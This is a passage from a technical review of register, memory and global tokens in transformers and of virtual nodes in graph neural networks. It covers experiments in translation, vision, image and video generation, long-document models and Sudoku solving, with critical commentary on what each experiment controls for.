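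In the six-layer model, 20 memory tokens add 0.9 points. In the four-layer model, the gain is below 0.2 and doesn't grow with the number of tokens. Neither comparison controls for computation. Adding 20 memory tokens to a 20-word sentence doubles the number of positions the encoder processes, and a plain model with similar extra computation might improve as much.

Forcing all communication through memory lowers the score by about eight points. Burtsev and colleagues attribute most of this drop to what they think is the difficulty of training the design, which has twice as many encoder layers and learned faster with 10 memory tokens than with 20.

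Gains outside translation were smaller. In Transformer-XL, a language model that reuses vectors from the preceding stretch of text, 20 memory tokens lowered perplexity from 24.09 to 23.95 at best. The team also added memory tokens to a pretrained BERT during fine-tuning and reported improvements on six of nine language-understanding scores, counting the best of five setups for each. No single setup improved all six. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, five memory tokens raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.0%. Accuracy fell to 60.2% when the classifier read the memory tokens instead of [CLS], so they did not summarize the input better than [CLS] on this task.

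### Does the translation model store anything?

The attention maps are consistent with the model writing to memory and reading from it. In the first encoder layers, memory tokens attend to words. In the middle layers they attend mostly to one another, and in the last layer each attends mostly to itself. The decoder attends to blocks of memory tokens as it generates the translation. However, the maps show only attention weights, which in BERT were a poor guide to what information heads pass on.

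Burtsev and colleagues also changed the number of memory tokens at test time, without further training:

| Memory tokens in training | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.75 | 15.91 | 18.22 | **25.07** | 12.39 | 7.87 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 8.58 | 9.75 | 14.51 | **25.58** | 7.51 |

They conclude that the tokens are critical to the trained model. But the model trained with ten tokens translates worse with 30 than with none, even though adding tokens removes no stored information. The low scores must therefore come at least partly from unfamiliar input. To test whether the tokens store information, one could replace the encoder's final memory vectors with averages over many sentences, as researchers later did with registers.

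Fine-tuning lets a model use added memory tokens. A four-layer model with five memory tokens was given five more at a time and trained for five epochs after each addition. Its BLEU score had risen from 19.17 to 19.41 by the time it had 20 tokens. But it had also trained for 15 more epochs than the original, and there is no comparison with a five-token model trained for as long.

### Registers in three vision transformers

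Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT3, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 from scratch with and without four register tokens. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared from all three models. Each table cell gives the result without registers, then with them.

| Measure | DeiT3 | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 84.7 / 84.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 | 84.3 / 84.8 |
| Segmentation score | 38.9 / 39.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 46.6 / 47.9 |
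| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.511 / 0.512 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 0.378 / 0.366 |
| Object discovery (%) | 11.7 / 27.1 | 38.8 / 37.1 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

Registers hardly affect classification, but they greatly improve object discovery in DeiT3 and DINOv2. The discovery method, LOST, finds an object by comparing patches, so a few abnormal patches can distort its results. Even with registers, DINOv2 scores below the original DINO's 61.9% on object discovery.

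With registers, OpenCLIP gets slightly worse at object discovery. For this model, LOST used the value vectors, which don't show the outliers even without registers, so registers had little to fix. This explains the lack of a gain but not the drop, which also appears on two other image datasets.

Registers seem to take over the role of the outlier patches and leave the other patches much as they were. In DINOv2 without registers, a probe identified the aircraft model from a high-norm outlier patch 73.3% of the time and from an ordinary patch 15.5% of the time. With one register, it scored 71.1% from the register and 14.5% from an ordinary patch. Probes also predicted an ordinary patch's position about equally well without registers (66.3%) and with four (65.8%). The gains in segmentation therefore probably come from the few patches that would otherwise have become outliers.

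Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed in DINOv2-g that registers eliminate the outliers and clean up the feature maps without reducing performance.

### One register or sixteen

Darcet and colleagues also trained DINOv2-L with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register removed the visible artifacts and brought most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. Those tasks seem to have an optimal number of registers, whereas ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more.

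The first register seems to give the outliers somewhere to form other than the image. Later registers can't help in that way, because there are no visible artifacts left to remove. They might add useful capacity, or simply computation. Four registers increase the number of arithmetic operations by less than 2%, and 16 by up to 6%. The experiment doesn't include a model that uses the same 6% for something else, such as slightly wider layers.

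The ImageNet gains probably do not come from storing details of the image, because DINOv2 models classified images almost as well after researchers replaced the registers with averages over many images. The additional registers may supply more values that are the same for every image. They may also make training easier, in which case the finished network would not need their content. However, those tests used models with four registers, and a model with 16 might use some of them differently.

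### What registers leave unrepaired

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi and colleagues) treats high norms as one symptom of lazy aggregation, its name for the tendency to represent an image's content in background patches. Registers removed the high norms but not this tendency. Adding them slightly reduced how often the patch most similar to [CLS] fell on the labelled object, from 42.7% to 41.5% of images for a vision transformer trained on class labels and from 39.8% to 37.6% for OpenCLIP.

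Deleting the half of the image patches most similar to [CLS] from the input did not reduce accuracy, and in one model accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Deleting the least similar patches caused a sharp drop. The network therefore doesn't need the pixels in the [CLS]-like patches, and evidently doesn't need those positions either. In a second test, enlarging the patches from 16 to 28 pixels across reduced the proportion of background patches by about 10%. The most [CLS]-like patch then fell on the object in 52% of images instead of 44%, but classification accuracy dropped from 62% to 55%. Larger patches also blur fine detail and leave fewer positions, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

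Their remedy adds no tokens. It changes how the model builds the [CLS] vector at the end of the network. For each patch $i$, they smooth the vector $x_i$ across its coordinates to get $\hat x_i$, then score every coordinate $j$:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\hat x_{ij}}{|\hat x_{ij}-x_{ij}|+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A positive value gets a high score if smoothing barely changes it, and Shi and colleagues expect such values to be more common in object patches. Each coordinate of [CLS] becomes the average of that coordinate's values in the $K$ patches with the highest scores for it.

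With this change, the patch most similar to [CLS] fell on the object in 55.1% of images for the label-trained model, 50.1% for CLIP and 69.7% for DINO. Part of this increase comes from the design, because [CLS] is now an average of selected patches and should resemble them. Segmentation is a more independent check. In a model trained on images and captions, averaging the best 98 patches instead of all 196 raised the segmentation score from 13.5 to 75.9 and ImageNet accuracy from 55.3% to 56.2%.

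The high norms also disappeared, although the models still used softmax attention and had no registers. A vision transformer can therefore use softmax attention without developing high-norm patches. Its heads may still use sinks with ordinary norms, as heads do in some language models with extra normalization.

### Memory across repeated steps

Memory tokens make a far larger difference in the Sudoku solver that Sapunov trained. The network applies one block up to 18 times, and a small learned router determines when each token stops. Because the memory tokens persist across steps, they could hold intermediate results.

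With 8, 16 or 32 memory tokens, all three training runs solved between 54% and 58% of the puzzles. With 4 or 64 tokens, two of the three runs did about as well and the third solved about 5%. Without memory tokens, every run failed.

The extra positions alone seem unlikely to explain the difference, since eight memory tokens add only 10% to the puzzle's 81 cells. But the networks without memory also stopped after an average of 7.8 steps, compared with 17.9 for those with eight memory tokens, so they used much less computation. Sapunov reports that no network without memory succeeded at any depth setting he tried.

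He also trained networks with a penalty on the number of steps, to see whether memory can replace them:

| Memory tokens | Average steps | Puzzles solved (%) | Token updates per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.6 | 57.1 | 1,032 |
| 16 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 1,116 |
| 32 | 10.3 | 56.9 | 1,163 |
| 64 | 8.3 | 54.9 | 1,196 |

The last column is the number of steps multiplied by the number of tokens, including the 81 cells. Networks with more memory need fewer steps but don't use less computation by this measure. Each row comes from a single training run. More steps can also help without more memory. One network trained with the penalty solved 52% of puzzles after 18 steps and 66% after 36.

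The attention pattern is consistent with storage. In one head, 34% of the cells' attention goes to memory tokens, and in two others, about 80% of the memory tokens' attention goes to the cells. But the memory tokens may mainly make the network easier to train. With the usual starting value for the router, tokens stopped after about two steps, and only 4 of 13 runs escaped this pattern. Networks with 8 to 32 memory tokens trained successfully when they started with a low probability of stopping. Since the runs with 4 or 64 tokens either succeeded or failed almost completely, depending on the random seed, the networks without memory could also have failed because training rarely finds a solution.

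### Registers in image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. A diffusion transformer must make a prediction at every patch, so discarding the information in any patch raises the training loss. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, found no lasting high-norm patches in such models. If registers helped only by removing these outliers, they should not help here.

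Registers help considerably in models that generate pixels directly. In the smallest one, adding 32 registers lowered FID, a measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 7.39 to 5.30 at 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and from 4.80 to 3.80 at 600. The registers also developed high norms, which no patch had done in the model without them. Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that the network benefits from outliers but can't form them in patches that its predictions depend on.

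The registers have different roles. A linear probe identified the class of the image about 90% of the time from some registers, but only about 2% of the time from those with the highest norms. The informative registers also attended to distinct parts of the picture, such as a bird's beak or the jungle behind it. So high norms and global information, which occur together in DINOv2's outlier patches, appear in different tokens when the network has enough spare ones.

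The effect also depends on where the registers enter this 12-layer network (layers 0 to 11):

| Registers | Layers | FID, 80 epochs | FID, 120 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.4 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 4–11 | 12.8 | 8.37 |
| 16 | 4–11 | 10.2 | 6.80 |
| 32 | 4–11 | 9.59 | 6.45 |
| 32 | 0–11 | 19.3 | 11.9 |
| 32 | 0–4 | 19.6 | 12.3 |

Registers in all 12 layers add more computation than registers in the last eight, yet they bring no benefit, so this comparison partly controls for computation. Training time doesn't explain the gain either. The 32 registers increase the number of tokens by an eighth in the layers that have them, and the model with registers from layer 4 does better after 80 epochs than the plain model does after 120. Starodubcev and colleagues think that the early layers have no meaningful content for registers to collect, so registers added there pass on uninformative signals.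 In support of this, probes found less information in registers that were present from the first layer.

Registers are less useful when the model generates a compressed version of the image. They improved FID from 10.40 to 9.40 with one common kind of compression, but worsened it from 6.58 to 7.48 in a model that generates the features of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Registers inside the encoder can still help such a generator. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* reports an FID of 4.16 with features from a DINOv2 encoder trained without registers and 3.95 when the encoder was trained with them.

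Some image generators already contain tokens that work like registers. One recent design adds several copies of a class label's vector to the sequence to specify what to draw. In the smallest pixel model, this lowered FID from 7.39 to 4.71. Blank registers gave nearly 80% of that improvement, so most of it doesn't depend on the extra class information.

Video generation gives a more mixed picture. Zhou, Geng and Guo (2026), in *JVT*, trained a pixel-space video model on clips of human actions. At the default setting, their measure of the difference between generated and real videos was 136.5 without registers and 137.9 with them. Registers helped only when the team used them for guidance. At each step, the trained model makes one prediction with registers, $v_r$, and one without, $v_{nr}$, and then exaggerates the difference:

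$$v=v_r+w\,(v_r-v_{nr}),\qquad w\ge 0 .$$

Guidance lowered the score to 129.2. It requires 50% more network evaluations, but two finer sampling methods that used even more evaluations worsened the scores of the model without registers, to 145.2 and 167.4. The gain from guidance is still only weak evidence that the registers store anything. Because the network always had registers in training, removing them makes its prediction worse, and steering away from a worse prediction can improve the result whatever the registers contain. Guidance did not consistently help on three less varied sets of videos.

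### Template tokens that acquire content

Tokens that enter an image generator with almost no content may still gain content inside it. Qwen-Image, an image generator from Alibaba, uses a language model to encode the user's request. The encoded text ends with five formatting tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) first checked what these tokens contain when they enter the generator by replacing them with averages over 100 other requests. The new images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, though the object changed in a few cases.

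On short requests, these five formatting tokens received 76% of the attention from image tokens to the text. Li and colleagues tested whether the formatting tokens acquire content by blocking them from attending to other tokens, using a version of the model that generates an image in one step. The model still drew the right object when the formatting tokens could not attend to the words of the request, but blocking their attention to the image tokens made the object disappear once the block covered the first two layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the request first shapes the image tokens, and that the formatting tokens then collect the object's identity from the image tokens and make it available to later layers.

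This is better evidence for storage than a probe, because it comes from changing the computation. But blocking attention to the image also forces the formatting tokens to attend elsewhere, which may give them vectors that disrupt later layers. A cleaner test would swap only these tokens' vectors between runs on two images, partway through the network.

Removing heads also gave ambiguous results. Li and colleagues switched off 288 of the 1,440 heads for most of generation and measured how often the image matched the request. Accuracy was 76.1% with all heads and fell to 75.5% without the heads that attended most to the request's words, 69.6% without those that attended most to the formatting tokens, and 51.3% when the heads were chosen at random. Heads that attend to the formatting tokens therefore matter more than those that attend directly to the request, but less than typical heads, many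 of which only connect parts of the image.

### Registers with a task and registers without one

An ordinary register has no assigned task, but a designer can make a register carry useful information by giving it one. *Putting Registers to Work* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) uses a register to decide which patches a vision transformer can drop to save time. At certain layers, the model compares the register's query with every patch's key and discards the patches with the lowest scores. A learned function of the register's vector also sets how many patches to drop at each layer. Both decisions depend on the register, so its vector has to be informative. When the model kept half of the patches, it processed images for segmentation 1.3 times as fast and scored 47.0.

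A network may not use new registers if it already has working sinks. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, found this while adapting a pretrained model that controls a simulated robot from three cameras. The model's attention concentrated on the same few patch positions whatever the cameras showed, and the 12 most attended positions received 31.9% of all attention to the images. The team traced this to the learned position vectors of the vision encoder, SigLIP, one of which had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22.

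They added eight registers per camera to the encoder, more blank tokens to the rest of the model, and a learned sink to every attention layer of its two later transformers. Early in the main training run, the old positions were still sinks and the registers had barely changed. The team then moved the sinks by hand, copying the position vectors of the most attended patches into the registers and replacing each original with the average of its neighbours. The training loss rose but recovered within a few hundred steps, and attention began to follow the objects and the robot's grippers.

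The quick recovery suggests that the network did not depend on those particular patches, much as *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found by moving outliers without retraining. It also shows why a network can keep using image patches as sinks when better places are available, since training may do little to move sinks that already work. Larchenko and colleagues did not run a comparison without the new tokens, and they report no evidence that the change made the robot more successful.

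### What current vision models use

Registers are now a standard option in large vision encoders, though not all encoders use them. *DINOv3* compared three methods in its seven-billion-parameter model: four registers, a learned bias in attention, and a gate on the value vectors. Some high-norm patches remained with the gate, and the released DINOv3 models have four registers. SigLIP2, which many vision-language models use as their encoder, still has outliers. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* treats them by adding registers after training, which improves images generated from SigLIP2's features.

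Even with registers, DINOv3's patch vectors became steadily less useful for tasks such as segmentation during long training runs of models with more than 300 million parameters. A separate technique, Gram anchoring, corrected this by keeping the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

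## Global and latent tokens when they are the only route between positions

When every token can attend to every other, a network doesn't have to use what an added token contains. Some designs remove most of these direct links, so a few special tokens must carry information between distant positions. This is usually done to save computation, because full attention compares all $n^2$ pairs among $n$ tokens.

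### A relay between words

Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Transformer*, let each word attend only to itself, its two neighbours, its original embedding $e_i$ and one shared relay node. The relay attends to itself and to all the words. Leaving out normalization and a nonlinearity, each round updates every word $h_i$ and then the relay $s$:

$$h_i^t=\mathrm{Attn}(h_i^{t-1};\;h_{i-1}^{t-1},h_i^{t-1},h_{i+1}^{t-1},e_i,s^{t-1}),\qquad s^t=\mathrm{Attn}(s^{t-1};\;s^{t-1},h_1^t,\dots,h_n^t).$$

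The query comes from the vector before the semicolon, and the keys and values come from the vectors after it. The relay starts as the average of the word embeddings.

Guo and colleagues tested whether one relay can connect distant positions by training the model to output the sum of ten flagged vectors among 200. They also removed each kind of link in turn on this task and two language tasks.

| Version | Error on the sum | Inference between sentences (%) | Finding names in text (F1) |
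|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.028 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| No links to the relay | 0.154 | 84.0 | 89.4 |
| No links between neighbours | 0.036 | 77.6 | 79.4 |

Without the relay, the error on the sum is more than five times larger, but the language scores fall by only about two points. The relay matters most when the answer depends on distant positions, which is less common in single sentences.

### Global tokens for long documents

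Ainslie, Ontañón and colleagues (2020), in *ETC*, used many such relays, called global tokens, to process long documents. A global token can attend to every position, and every position can attend to it. Ordinary tokens otherwise attend only to tokens within a radius $r$. With $n_l$ ordinary and $n_g$ global tokens, each head computes about

$$n_g(n_g+n_l)+n_l(n_g+2r+1)$$

scores. For a text of 4,096 tokens, with 230 global tokens and a radius of 84, this comes to 2.6 million. Full attention over the text alone would need 16.8 million.

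Without global tokens, information could move at most 84 positions per layer. Reaching the last token from the first would take 49 layers, but the base model has only 12. With a global token, two layers are enough, because the global token attends to the first token in one layer and the last token attends to the global token in the next.

The number of attention scores grows in proportion to the length of the text only if the number of global tokens stays fixed. For texts of 8,192 tokens, Ainslie and colleagues used 460 global tokens, which brings the total to 9.1 million scores, 3.5 times as many as for texts half as long.

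In pretraining, each sentence has its own global token. An extra objective trains the model to predict the summary vectors of hidden sentences from the visible ones. On questions about Wikipedia articles, adding this objective raised the F1 score for finding the right passage from 0.692 to 0.717. On two other question-answering datasets, the gain was less than half a point. Training the global tokens directly to summarize their sentences can therefore help, but most of the performance doesn't depend on it.

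*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) instead gave global attention to tokens already in the input, such as [CLS] or the words of a question. On WikiHop, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, accuracy was 72.2% with global attention and 65.5% without it, when both versions used a single set of projection matrices. Information could also travel without global tokens, because each token could attend to 256 tokens on either side, giving a reach of about 3,000 positions over 12 layers. Accuracy may have dropped without global attention because information had to take this longer route, or because distant paragraphs could no longer attend directly to the question.

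Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Big Bird*, added random links to the local and global ones. They also compared making existing tokens global with adding new global tokens, which they expected to give the model more room to store context. The model with new tokens scored higher on finding passages in Wikipedia articles (73.9 against 70.8), lower on the trivia dataset TriviaQA (78.7 against 79.5) and the same on WikiHop, so the results don't show a general advantage for added tokens.

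### What BigBird's theorems prove

Zaheer and colleagues prove that sparse attention with a global token can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. More exactly, take a continuous function $f$ that maps $n$ vectors with entries between 0 and 1 to $n$ vectors. For any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a sparse transformer $g$ with

$$d_p(f,g)=\Big(\int\|f(X)-g(X)\|_p^p\,dX\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon .$$

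The links must include a star, in which one global token connects to all the others.

The main step of the proof gives each token a number that is unique to that token and the whole sequence. The proof first rounds all entries to a grid with spacing $\delta$ and converts each token $k$, with its $d$ coordinates, into a number $l_k$. The global token starts with a larger number $g_0$. Then, for each token in order:

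1. Token $k$ reads the global token and changes its number to $f_k=\delta^{-d}(g_{k-1}-l_k)+l_k$, which now encodes the first $k$ tokens.
2. The global token reads all positions and changes its number to $g_k=\delta^{-nd}(f_k-l_{k+1})+g_{k-1}$, which makes this information available to the next token.

After the last token, the global token's number encodes the whole sequence, and one more layer passes it to every position. Feed-forward layers then map each unique number to the correct output.

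A trained model could not come close to implementing this construction. For ten tokens with one coordinate each and a grid spacing of 0.1, the global token's number reaches about $10^{120}$, while 32-bit floating point can only represent numbers up to about $10^{38}$. Mapping the numbers to outputs would take about $10^{11}$ feed-forward layers. The theorem therefore shows that linking positions only through a global token is enough in principle, but not how much a trained global token holds.

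Universal approximation also does not require a global token. *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough* (2020) covers sliding windows with or without global tokens. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) requires only that any token can reach any other over several layers.

A second theorem shows that an encoder and decoder with sparse attention can simulate any Turing machine, assuming unlimited numerical precision. A third result describes a task for which sparse attention needs many more layers than full attention. The task is to find, for each of $n$ unit vectors, the vector in the sequence farthest from it. Full attention can do this in one layer because it compares all pairs. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer with only about $n$ links per layer needs nearly $n$ layers. A global token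 gives every pair of positions a two-step path, but a short path is not enough when a few vectors must carry the details of all the others.

### Chunks that communicate only through memory

*GMAT* (Gupta and Berant, 2020) tested this kind of communication by cutting a text into chunks. Each token could attend to its own chunk and to a set of learned memory tokens, which could attend to everything. Information could therefore pass between chunks only through the memory tokens.

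The most extreme test split 512-token texts into chunks of eight tokens. A model derived from BERT mispredicted 53.1% of hidden words without memory and 33.0% with 64 memory tokens, not far from the 29.2% of a model with 512-token chunks. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph, the F1 score was 14.6 without memory and 84.2 with it, compared with 88.6 for ordinary BERT.

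The SQuAD result is strong evidence that the memory carries specific content. Nearly every word of the paragraph is in a different chunk from the question, so the model can't find the answer unless the memory carries information about the question or the paragraph between chunks. The model without memory was trained separately, so the gap isn't merely the effect of removing a token the model had learned to use.

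Memory tokens sometimes helped only after the model was changed to support them. In Gupta and Berant's tests on arithmetic questions about short passages, cutting the input into two chunks lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 62.2%, and adding 30 memory tokens lowered it to 51.4%. Accuracy rose to 86.7% when they gave the memory tokens their own projection matrices for collecting information. This fits Burtsev and colleagues' view that training difficulties caused most of the drop in performance when they restricted their translation model in a similar way.

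Gupta and Berant used 8, 30 or 64 memory tokens depending on the task, and compared each size only with no memory, so their results can't show how performance changes as the memory shrinks. They also tested a stricter bottleneck, in which the model discards all the word vectors after the ninth of its 12 layers. The last three layers must reconstruct a vector for every word from 64 memory vectors and the position embeddings. The model still scored 87.1 on SQuAD, so 64 vectors can retain most of the detail needed to locate an answer in a passage of up to 384 tokens.

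### Inducing points and latent arrays

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Set Transformer*, had earlier used learned vectors to connect the elements of a set. They call these vectors inducing points. If $X$ contains $n$ elements and $I$ contains $m$ inducing points, a block computes

$$H=\mathrm{Attn}(I;\,X),\qquad Y=\mathrm{Attn}(X;\,H).$$

The inducing points first attend to the elements, and the elements then attend to the result, $H$. With $n$ elements and $m$ inducing points, this takes $2nm$ attention scores instead of $n^2$. A residual connection preserves each element's own vector, so only information about other elements has to pass through $H$.

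With one inducing point, the second softmax attends to only one vector, so every element receives the same message. With $m$ points, each element can receive a different mixture of $m$ value vectors from each head. Reducing $m$ therefore limits how far the network can tailor the information each element receives about the rest of the set.

Whether this limit matters depends on the task. Lee and colleagues trained models to count the distinct characters in sets of six to ten handwritten ones. Full attention reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for a model that processed the elements separately before pooling them. A model with one inducing point beat the pooling model, and accuracy tended to rise with more points. But in sorting 100 to 500 images into four clusters, 16 inducing points did better than full attention, scoring 0.921 against 0.902 on a measure of agreement with the true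 clusters. Lee and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck helps the network learn global structure. Four clusters also take little information to describe, so passing that information through 16 vectors may lose little of it.

*Perceiver* (2021) moves nearly all the computation into the learned vectors. An array $Z$ of $N$ latent tokens supplies the queries, and the $M$ input elements in $X$ supply the keys and values:

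$$Z\leftarrow Z+\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(ZW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)XW_V .$$

A deep transformer then processes only the latents $Z$. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so full attention between pixels would need 2.5 billion scores per head. With 512 latents, for example, attention from the latents to the pixels needs 26 million scores per head, and each later layer needs about 262,000.

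The pixels reach the output only through the latents, so any information the latents don't collect is lost. *Perceiver* notes that a severe bottleneck can keep the network from capturing everything it needs, and lets the latents read the input again between stacks of layers. *Uncertainty-Aware Perceiver* (2024) notes that these stacks can share weights. With repeated reads, the latents can collect different details at each stage, but they can still hold only $N$ vectors at a time.

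The Recurrent Memory Transformer, which Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev introduced in 2022, puts the bottleneck between successive segments of a text. For a model with a causal mask, it places the memory $M_\tau$ on both sides of segment $X_\tau$:

$$[\,\cdot\,;\;\cdot\,;\;M_{\tau+1}]=\mathrm{Transformer}\big([M_\tau;\;X_\tau;\;M_\tau]\big).$$

The segment's tokens can attend to the first copy because it comes before them. The second copy comes after them, so it can collect information from the segment, and its output becomes the memory for the next one. Later tokens could attend to a single token at the start of the text, such as BOS, but it could not collect information from them.

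Each segment takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but old information must survive every update. If each update preserved 99% of some detail, 37% would remain after 99 updates. A smaller memory makes this harder because old and new information must fit into fewer vectors. Under full attention, a token can attend directly to the original passage.

### What image tokenizers store in each token

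Image tokenizers show more directly what such tokens learn to hold. A tokenizer compresses an image into a short sequence that another model can learn to generate. Schenkel, Schürmann and Taş (2026), in *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?*, trained a tokenizer whose encoder processes 256 image patches together with 256 learned registers and then discards the patches, so the decoder must rebuild the image from the registers alone. Another kind of tokenizer passes the transformed patches to the decoder instead.

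Training kept only the first $r$ tokens of the sequence, with $r$ drawn at random from 1 to 256. This encourages the model to put the most important information first. The table shows how much the reconstructed images differ from the originals (lower is better). In the aligned versions, an extra objective made the decoder's internal vectors resemble those of DINOv2.

| Tokens kept | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 192 | 256 |
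|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 344.7 | 77.9 | 7.83 | 3.73 | 2.55 | 1.79 | 1.46 | 1.29 |
| Patches | 395.8 | 40.9 | 6.71 | 4.15 | 2.78 | 1.70 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Registers, aligned | 410.8 | 83.9 | 6.59 | 4.48 | 3.02 | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| Patches, aligned | 408.1 | 11.6 | 6.18 | 4.80 | 3.44 | 1.92 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

With all 256 tokens, registers that started with no content reconstruct images as well as patches do, though the register encoder uses more computation because it processes twice as many tokens. Reconstruction from a single token cannot work because the tokenizer replaces each vector with one of 16,384 codes. One token therefore holds only 14 bits, enough to distinguish 16,384 images, while 32 tokens hold 448 bits.

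To find out what each token contributes, Schenkel and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a random code and measured which pixels changed. Many registers affected mainly one area of the image, although the design didn't assign them to specific areas. Others affected the image more diffusely, and a substantial number changed it very little. With alignment, some registers had virtually no effect.

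The low-effect registers were more common late in the sequence, possibly because training rarely used late registers. The decoder received the last token in only one of every 256 examples on average. But the patch tokenizer had the same schedule, and its aligned version still improved between 192 and 256 tokens, while the aligned register version barely did. Unlike late patches, which start with their own content, late registers depend on the model learning what they should collect. Replacing one token at a time can also understate a token's role if another token holds the same information.

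A design that forces the registers to carry the image makes them informative as a group, but training determines how the information is divided among them, so some can remain nearly unused.

### Which designs remain in use

Learned latent tokens are still common where a model needs a short representation of a large input. Image tokenizers use them, and *From Mice to Trains* (2026) describes inducing points as an option for statistical inference on graphs. Graph neural networks also use virtual nodes, which are closely related to the relay.

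Large language models have mostly not adopted dedicated global tokens. One reason may be that these tokens suit models that read in both directions. Under a causal mask, a global token at the start can't collect information from later positions, and one at the end can't pass information back to earlier ones. The original designs already reflected this problem, since Beltagy and colleagues used sliding windows without global tokens for left-to-right language modelling, and Zaheer and colleagues kept full attention in the decoder.

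Full attention has also become practical for much longer texts. Gupta and Berant lacked the memory to train it on 2,048 tokens, while Qiu and colleagues' 2025 models handled 32,000. Current models that make attention more efficient use other methods. Most of Gemma-4's layers attend to a window of recent tokens, MiniMax-M3 attends to selected blocks of text, and most of Kimi K3's layers use linear attention. The fixed-size summary in linear attention resembles a recurrent memory, but it is part of the layer rather than a set of tokens.

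### When the network has other routes

These designs show that training can make blank tokens carry detailed content. Registers in an ordinary vision transformer could therefore do the same, but there is much less need for this because patches can attend to one another directly.

GMAT shows that the benefit can shrink when chunks are longer. With chunks of 512 tokens instead of eight, adding 64 memory tokens left perplexity on Wikipedia unchanged at about 3.95. The memory was still the only link between chunks, but the text within each chunk supplied nearly all the information the model could use. On books, where distant text is more informative, perplexity fell slightly, from 4.40 to 4.35.

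On SQuAD, the same model uses full attention, because Gupta and Berant limited inputs to 384 tokens, which fit in one chunk. Memory tokens raised the F1 score from 88.5 to 89.2. This gain could come from stored information, extra computation, or a more convenient place for idle heads to attend. Swapping the memory vectors of two texts partway through the network would help separate these explanations. The swap should ruin the performance of the model with eight-token chunks. If it did little harm under full attention, the content of the memory could not explain the gain.

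## Virtual nodes in graph neural networks

A graph neural network usually lets each node exchange information only with its neighbours, much as sparse attention limits most words to nearby words. A virtual node is an artificial node joined to every other node, like a global token in a transformer. Researchers have compared virtual nodes with self-attention in theorems and on benchmarks, and the results indicate how much a single shared vector can do.

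### Message passing on a path of 20 nodes

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. In message passing, each node $v$ has a vector $h_v$. In every round, it adds up messages from its neighbours $N(v)$ and updates its vector:

$$m_v^{t+1}=\sum_{w\in N(v)}M(h_v^t,h_w^t,e_{vw}),\qquad h_v^{t+1}=U(h_v^t,m_v^{t+1}).$$

$M$ and $U$ are learned functions, and $e_{vw}$ describes the edge. A virtual node adds one more vector, $g$, which collects from all nodes and is available to all of them:

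$$g^{t+1}=U_g\big(g^t,\;\mathrm{agg}_j\,h_j^t\big),\qquad h_v^{t+1}=U\big(h_v^t,m_v^{t+1},g^t\big),$$

where agg is usually a sum or an average.

Suppose 20 nodes form a line. Information moves one edge per round, so it takes 19 rounds to get from node 1 to node 20. With a virtual node $g$, information from node 1 reaches $g$ in the first round and node 20 in the second. Two rounds are enough for a line of any length. But $g$ combines 20 vectors into one, and if it averages them, node 1's vector has a weight of only 1/20.

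### The master node and its contemporaries

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, called the virtual node a master node and described it as a "global scratch space" that every node reads from and writes to in each round of message passing. Its vector can be longer than those of the other nodes with only a modest increase in computation, because the master node adds only one link per node.

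Gilmer and colleagues used a master node to predict 13 properties of small molecules from the bonds alone, without the atoms' positions. It reduced the average error, measured as a multiple of chemists' target accuracy, from 3.47 to 2.62. Adding direct links between unbonded atoms instead reduced the error to 2.90, and using a more elaborate final step to combine the node vectors, with message passing unchanged, reduced it to 2.57. Gilmer and colleagues credit long-range interactions, but these molecules have at most nine atoms besides hydrogen and the networks ran for three to eight rounds, so few pairs of atoms were too far apart to exchange information. The master node may have helped mainly by summarizing the molecule.

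Two other papers from the same year used the extra node like a [CLS] token. In *Graph Classification via Deep Learning with Virtual Nodes* (2017), the node exchanges information with every other node, and its final vector represents the whole graph. The "dummy super node" in *Learning Graph-Level Representation for Drug Discovery* (2017) receives information from the atoms but sends none back, so it summarizes the graph without creating a shortcut between distant atoms.

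### The cost of imitating self-attention

Cai, Hy and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection Between MPNN and Graph Transformer*, asked when message passing with a virtual node can approximate a self-attention layer. It can do so cheaply for linear attention, which replaces $\exp(q\cdot k)$ with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$. Node $i$ then receives

$$\frac{\phi(q_i)^{\top}\sum_j\phi(k_j)\,v_j^{\top}}{\phi(q_i)^{\top}\sum_j\phi(k_j)} .$$

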